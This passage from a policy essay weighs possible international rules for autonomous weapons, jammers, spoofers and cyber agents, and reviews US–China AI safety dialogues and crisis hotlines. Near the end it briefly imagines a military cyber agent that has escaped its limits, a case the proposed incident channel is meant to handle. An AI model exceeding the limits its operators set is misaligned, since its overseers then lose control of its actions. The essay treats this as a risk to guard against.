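A rule based on targets might read: "No state may use an autonomous system to strike, jam, deceive or break into another state's nuclear command, early-warning sensors, hospitals or civil navigation services." Such a rule treats explosives, noise and code alike. It nearly always covers System C, because civilian receivers use the signal that System C imitates. It covers the other three systems only if their target is on the list. A victim would usually notice a breach, but could not tell whether software or an officer had chosen the target. States could avoid this problem by banning the interference whether a person or software decides on it,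 as the 1972 agreements did for verification satellites. This would demand a lot of the United States, China and Russia, which would all have to give up attacks that their doctrines include.

The list would also be hard to write. Naming the satellites that a state's nuclear forces share with its army would help an enemy identify valuable targets. A state can also list too many systems, protecting ordinary forces by calling them nuclear. States could avoid most of these problems by listing only the huge fixed warning radars, whose positions anyone can find, and networks that serve only nuclear command. But such a short list would have omitted the coastal radar in the Westland and Eastland crisis.

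A rule based on function might read: "Any system that selects a target and acts on it by force, signal or code without human intervention must work within limits of target, area and time that a person has set, and a person must be able to stop it." This would cover all four systems, although System D could fall outside it if states kept the Geneva exception for targets that people have named. As drafted, the rule also covers a company's security software when it blocks an intruder, so the drafters would have to confine it to action against other people's equipment. Other states could verify almost none of this, because a software update can make a jammer adaptive without changing how it looks. The rule suits national policy better than a treaty, because a ministry can inspect its own software. The Pentagon's directive would come close to this rule if the department removed the cyber exemption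 and said plainly that jammers are weapons.

A rule by situation might read: "In agreed border zones, and in any crisis that either side has declared, a person must approve each target before a system strikes, jams, deceives or enters it." This rule covers systems A, B and C inside the zone. It covers system D only during a declared crisis, since a network has no border zone. The main weakness is that a government considering a first strike has little reason to declare a crisis.

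For radio, neighbours could check part of such a rule, as the Baltic states did when they traced interference to its source. But the zone would have to be very wide. Suppose a civilian navigation receiver works until interference is 1,000 times (30 dB) stronger than the satellite signal of −128.5 dBm, so that it fails above −98.5 dBm. A 100-watt jammer transmits at 50 dBm, so its signal must lose 148.5 dB before it reaches the receiver. The GPS frequency and the constant in the free-space formula account for 96.4 dB of that loss. The other 52.1 dB requires a distance of about 400 kilometres. This is roughly how far a transmitter on the ground can reach an airliner at cruising height, so a 50-kilometre zone would do little to protect aviation. It would make more sense to limit the signal's strength at the border. European telecoms regulators already agree on such limits for mobile phone networks.

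| Scope | A: loitering munition | B: jammer | C: spoofer | D: cyber agent | What another state could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | covered | if civilians depend on the radar | covered near civilian traffic | if civilians depend on the network | the harm, but not what the commander foresaw |
| Target | if the radar is on the list | if the radar is on the list | nearly always | if the network is on the list | the interference, but not who or what chose it |
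| Function | covered | covered | covered | covered, unless named targets are exempt | almost nothing |
| Situation | in the zone or a crisis | in the zone or a crisis | in the zone or a crisis | in a declared crisis | where a signal comes from, but not who approved it |

If the aim is to prevent a crisis between nuclear powers, an unconditional ban on interfering with a few named targets looks best, because it depends least on knowing what happened inside the other side's system. It would not restrict most jamming and hacking, which makes it easier to accept but less protective.

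### Objections to a wider scope

Widening the talks on autonomous weapons could make them collapse. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warned in *Dilemmas in the policy debate on autonomous weapon systems* (2025) that adding new technologies could reopen the description of these weapons and take the CCW group "back to square one". The warning mainly concerned software that advises on targets, but jammers would raise the same difficulty. SIPRI also thought that covering further subjects, including escalation, would require either more meetings or shallower ones. It valued the group as one of the few places where major powers still discuss arms control, so a breakdown would endanger more than a text on autonomous weapons. The stakes are higher now that the CCW has told the group to draft an instrument by 2028.

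This is a good argument against putting jammers into the Geneva text, but it does not rule out a separate agreement. The US–Soviet agreements involved only two governments, and military officers negotiated the ones on incidents at sea and dangerous activities. However, SIPRI points out that separate talks may duplicate work or reach incompatible results, and that the rivalries that slow one forum tend to recur in others.

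A harder objection is that such rules would be difficult to verify. Rosen (2024), in *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust*, calls it "virtually impossible" to verify whether and when armed forces have used AI tools in war. The tools need not change a weapon's physical signature, and many systems can run with or without them. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because monitoring good enough to catch cheating often exposes too much to the other side. The problem is acute for jammers because an inspector who could read a jammer's software would learn how to defeat it. Beams leave little evidence even when they injure someone. In 1997 a Canadian pilot and a US Navy officer suffered eye injuries, apparently from a laser, after photographing a Russian merchant ship near the coast of Washington state. The Pentagon could not establish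 that the beam came from the ship.

One partial solution is to regulate the interference itself, regardless of what software controls it. A state then needs to know only that someone has jammed its radar, and from where. This works fairly well for a ground transmitter that stays on for days, less well for an aircraft that jams for ten minutes, and poorly for hacking, where the victim may take months to identify the intruder.

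Technology may also change faster than diplomats can write rules for it. Perry World House replies that the relevant speed is how fast armed forces can absorb AI, which it thinks is slow enough for an agreement to cover capabilities that "remain in flux for years rather than months". It adds that testing standards for commercial AI are already partly public, so an agreement can refer to them. The reply is persuasive for nuclear command, where organisations change slowly, but less so for cyber agents, given how far they advanced in AISI's tests during 2026.

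Defenders have a stronger complaint about speed. A ship that launches decoys against an incoming missile has seconds to act, and a network under attack may have less. A duty to ask a person first would get people killed or lose the network. Any workable rule therefore has to let machines deflect a weapon in flight and cut off their own side's infected computers without approval. It can still require a person's approval before a system reaches into another country's network, since isolating one's own machines usually buys some time. Self-protection jamming is harder to regulate. The Westland jammer was protecting a patrol when it blinded the coastal radar, so an exemption for defence would have covered the whole incident. A better exemption would cover jamming a missile or the radar guiding it, but not a radar used only for surveillance.

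Some people would keep the focus on killing because Heyns's moral objection to machines that decide who dies does not apply to jamming. A treaty that covered both might suggest that killing and jamming are comparable, and states could bargain one against the other, for example by offering limits on jamming in return for a weaker ban on weapons that target people. These risks are another reason to keep the texts separate, but jamming may still need a rule. States limited the aiming of guns at sea without supposing that it was as bad as firing them.

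A broad rule could also make things worse. If a commander needs permission to jam a drone but not to shoot it down, the commander will probably shoot it down, and governments would lose one of their milder responses. This is a strong objection to rules drawn by function, which would burden all autonomous jamming, but it hardly applies to a ban on interfering with a few warning systems. Rosen also reports a suggestion by Kenneth Payne, the researcher who had language models play nuclear leaders, that if AI gives adversaries a decisive advantage, the most responsible course may be to add nothing to what the law already requires. That may be right for rules that bind only one side, but it is less convincing where both sides would be safer if their warning radars stayed on.

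### Joining the separate talks

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a UNIDIR policy note, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) propose connecting the specialist forums before anyone writes a new rule. They warn that because each forum looks at a narrow field, such as cyber or autonomous weapons, the current arrangement may leave loopholes. They want a single UN process on military AI that would start with shared principles and might later turn them into voluntary norms. States could still negotiate binding rules on particular uses elsewhere.

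The note also lists confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make each side's conduct easier to interpret. Governments could exchange information, give notice of certain exercises or deployments that involve AI, set up joint groups of technical experts, and report incidents and near misses. Notice of a deployment would help with System B, because a neighbour who knows that an automated jammer is on patrol has a more likely explanation for a blank screen than an attack. Reports of malfunctions would go beyond what the UN's directory of cyber contacts requires. But both measures rely on governments to reveal embarrassing or useful facts about themselves.

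Blanchard and Goussac (2025) interviewed officials from all the UN's regional groups for the SIPRI report *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They found that states may be missing a chance to align the weapons talks with the wider discussion of military AI, and that governments privately weigh many factors that rarely appear in the public debate, which remains stalled on whether to negotiate a treaty. They recommend building on the Geneva draft and taking account of the risks that AI poses in all "decisions to use force". That would bring in targeting software, but it would leave the status of jammers unsettled, as the Geneva talks did.

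### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The most specific recent proposals come from an unofficial US–China dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes papers by two participants. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a red line against AI that attacks nuclear command systems on its own, and protection for energy, finance and healthcare. Both proposals draw the line mainly by target. Jiang also proposes a military hotline so that either government could tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Neither government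 has publicly endorsed the proposals.

The two governments have agreed on something looser. China announced a dialogue on AI after their presidents met in May 2026, but the United States at first issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Both sides put the dialogue in writing after the Washington summit in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which match almost word for word. They set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI". *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, confirms both points.

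China's written accounts contain two further commitments. One is that AI "must be kept under human control" (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The other is an agreement to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces, which *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) attributes to a one-page statement from China's foreign ministry. Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower and firmer commitment in November 2024, when they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

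A wider promise exists only in one official's account. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks included this. Even if the two leaders did agree on it, a promise limited to major military operations would hardly cover a jammer on a routine patrol.

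In September, it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In the middle of that November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) still found no public information on who would staff it or what should follow an alert. Bessent has said that each side should be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. That would suit a cyber agent that has escaped its limits, if its owners notice, but it suits a jammer less well because it may not occur to anyone to treat a jammer as a model.

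Lonergan sees the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures without enforcement or verification, not as arms control. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would keep cooperation short of arms control, and argued in July for a modest exchange of technical practice on shared problems such as cyber threats and unreliable AI. This may well be the most that both governments will accept, but technical advice on reliability does not help a general staff work out why a screen has gone blank.

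A hotline might not help either if nobody answers. Baptista and Chen cite Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who recalls that Chinese officials refused American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. She writes that Chinese officers wait for the top leadership to settle on a response, which "may take days". In the Westland and Eastland crisis, only an hour passed between the first jamming and the proposal to strike.

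Routine contacts between officers may be easier to build on. From 18 to 20 November, the American and Chinese armed forces met in Shanghai to review their rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Those rules already cover encounters in which ships and aircraft would jam each other, so the officers could add a clause on interference without first defining autonomy. For the AI channel, the two governments could use the trigger from the 1971 agreement and require a call at any sign of interference with a warning system. The government making the call would not need to know whether the cause was a cyber agent, an officer with a jammer or a burning pipeline.
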